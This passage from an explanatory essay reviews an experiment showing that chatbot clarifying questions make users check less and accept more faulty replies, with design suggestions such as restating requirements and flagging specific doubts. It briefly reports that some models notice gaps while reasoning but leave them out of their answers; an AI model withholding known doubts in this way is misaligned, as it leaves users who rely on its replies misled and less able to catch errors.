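People who had answered questions also checked less. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading a reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others (d = −0.54, a medium-sized effect), and 60 seconds deciding what to do with it, compared with 81 (d = −0.42). They reported less need to double-check. They opened the assistant's sources for 37% of replies, compared with 46%, but that difference could be due to chance.

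The table shows how often people accepted a reply without asking for changes.

| Reply | No questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 46% | 60% |
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty in a part the assistant asked about | – | 60% |
| Faulty in the other part | – | 43% |

The overall difference has an effect size of d = 0.38. In their requests for changes, people mentioned the fault 23% of the time when it was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% when it was in the other part. People who were asked questions mentioned faults less often than people who were not (30% versus 38%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

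Clarifying questions made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty replies, but not noticeably worse at telling them apart. People accepted correct replies more often than faulty ones by 24 percentage points after questions and 22 points without them. Some of the increased acceptance was justified because the replies suited people's tastes better. They asked for changes based on taste in 11% of cases after questions, compared with 19% without them.

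People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted faulty replies more often, mostly when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about. When the fault was in the other part, the acceptance rate was 43%, close to the 39% among people who had answered no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once the assistant has asked about something and followed the answer, people treat that part of the task as settled. But those parts of the reply also matched people's stated tastes, whereas the assistant chose at random in the part it hadn't asked about, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting what they wanted. Adding a group whose tastes the assistant took from an earlier form would help to separate the two.

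### Signs of understanding and the need to check

When people talk to each other, a clarifying question is a sign that the listener is following, and it is reasonable to relax a little after answering one. In the smart lock case, the assistant had shown that it had registered who would install the lock, and people mistook this for evidence that the lock would arrive in time.

The decision whether to ask should account for this side effect. In the experiment, 39% of faulty replies were accepted when no questions had been asked, compared with 52% after questions. Suppose that a reply has a 10% chance of an unrelated fault that causes a loss of 10. The extra acceptance then adds 0.1 × 0.13 × 10 = 0.13 to the expected loss from asking, which is small compared with the 1 unit that asking saved in the first example. If the fault causes a loss of 100, as a mistake about medicine might, the added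 loss is 1.3, and asking does more harm than good unless something else catches the fault.

Zheng and colleagues held the number of faults constant, but good questions should prevent some. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to prevent a quarter of all faulty replies just to keep the number users accept from rising (0.75 × 52% = 39%). If questions prevented more than that, users would accept fewer faulty replies, even though they checked less.

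The experiment also weakens the case for relying on users to monitor chatbots, since close monitoring is evidently hard even for people who believe they do it. Participants had instructions to compare each reply with the requirements shown beside it, and 143 of the 180 said that they always or often check details when they use AI. Yet those who had answered no questions accepted 39% of the faulty replies. In a pilot study, only one person in 21 found an error that required comparing the reply with its sources. Participants did not have to use the lock they chose, however, and people might be more careful with their own money.

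A chatbot could make checking easier by putting each requirement next to the fact that is supposed to meet it, such as "needed within 7 days; delivery takes 14". The user could then see the conflict even if the model had missed it. Zheng and colleagues warn that just marking a topic as covered could make the problem worse. They also recommend that the system run extra checks on the parts it has asked about, where users are likely to be less careful, and sometimes ask users to compare a plan with their requirements. They didn't test these ideas, and they note that in earlier research people disliked measures that made them think harder, even when those measures reduced overreliance.

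Flagging doubt may help too. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. The doubt has to be specific to be useful. A buyer who reads "I couldn't find a weight limit for this bench" knows what to check, while a general warning under every reply gives no reason to check one part more than another. Some models already identify such gaps while reasoning but don't mention them in their answers, as in Chen, Wu and Chang's experiment with faulty requests, so developers could start by training them to report those gaps.

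### Which advice depends on whether chatbots understand

Most of this advice would also suit a human travel agent who understands customers perfectly well. The agent should ask about the date if a wrong guess would be expensive, repeat the booking before taking payment, and mention any doubt about the connection. Customers should say what they need and check the ticket. These recommendations depend on how serious mistakes are and on people leaving things unsaid, so they apply to chatbots whether or not chatbots understand language.

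Other choices depend on comprehension in the testable sense. If a model can reliably compare a delivery date with a deadline, it can do some of the checking for the user. If it often restates a requirement correctly and then fails to apply it, ordinary software should compare the dates instead. Developers can find out which is true by measuring the model's error rate on that task.

Pütz and Esposito's advice to teach users rather than machines depends more on their theory. Teaching users makes sense whether or not the theory is right, but the case against improving the machines is much weaker, because training has made models better at deciding when to ask questions. That improvement is a reason to train them even if it is only greater skill at communicating.

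The wider, disputed sense of understanding matters most when designers decide what a chatbot should be allowed to claim. People who think understanding requires conscious experience will probably regard a chatbot's "I understand" as false, while those who think using words correctly is enough may regard it as sometimes true. Designers can avoid the dispute by having the chatbot restate the request instead, as in "You need the lock by Friday", which the user can check.
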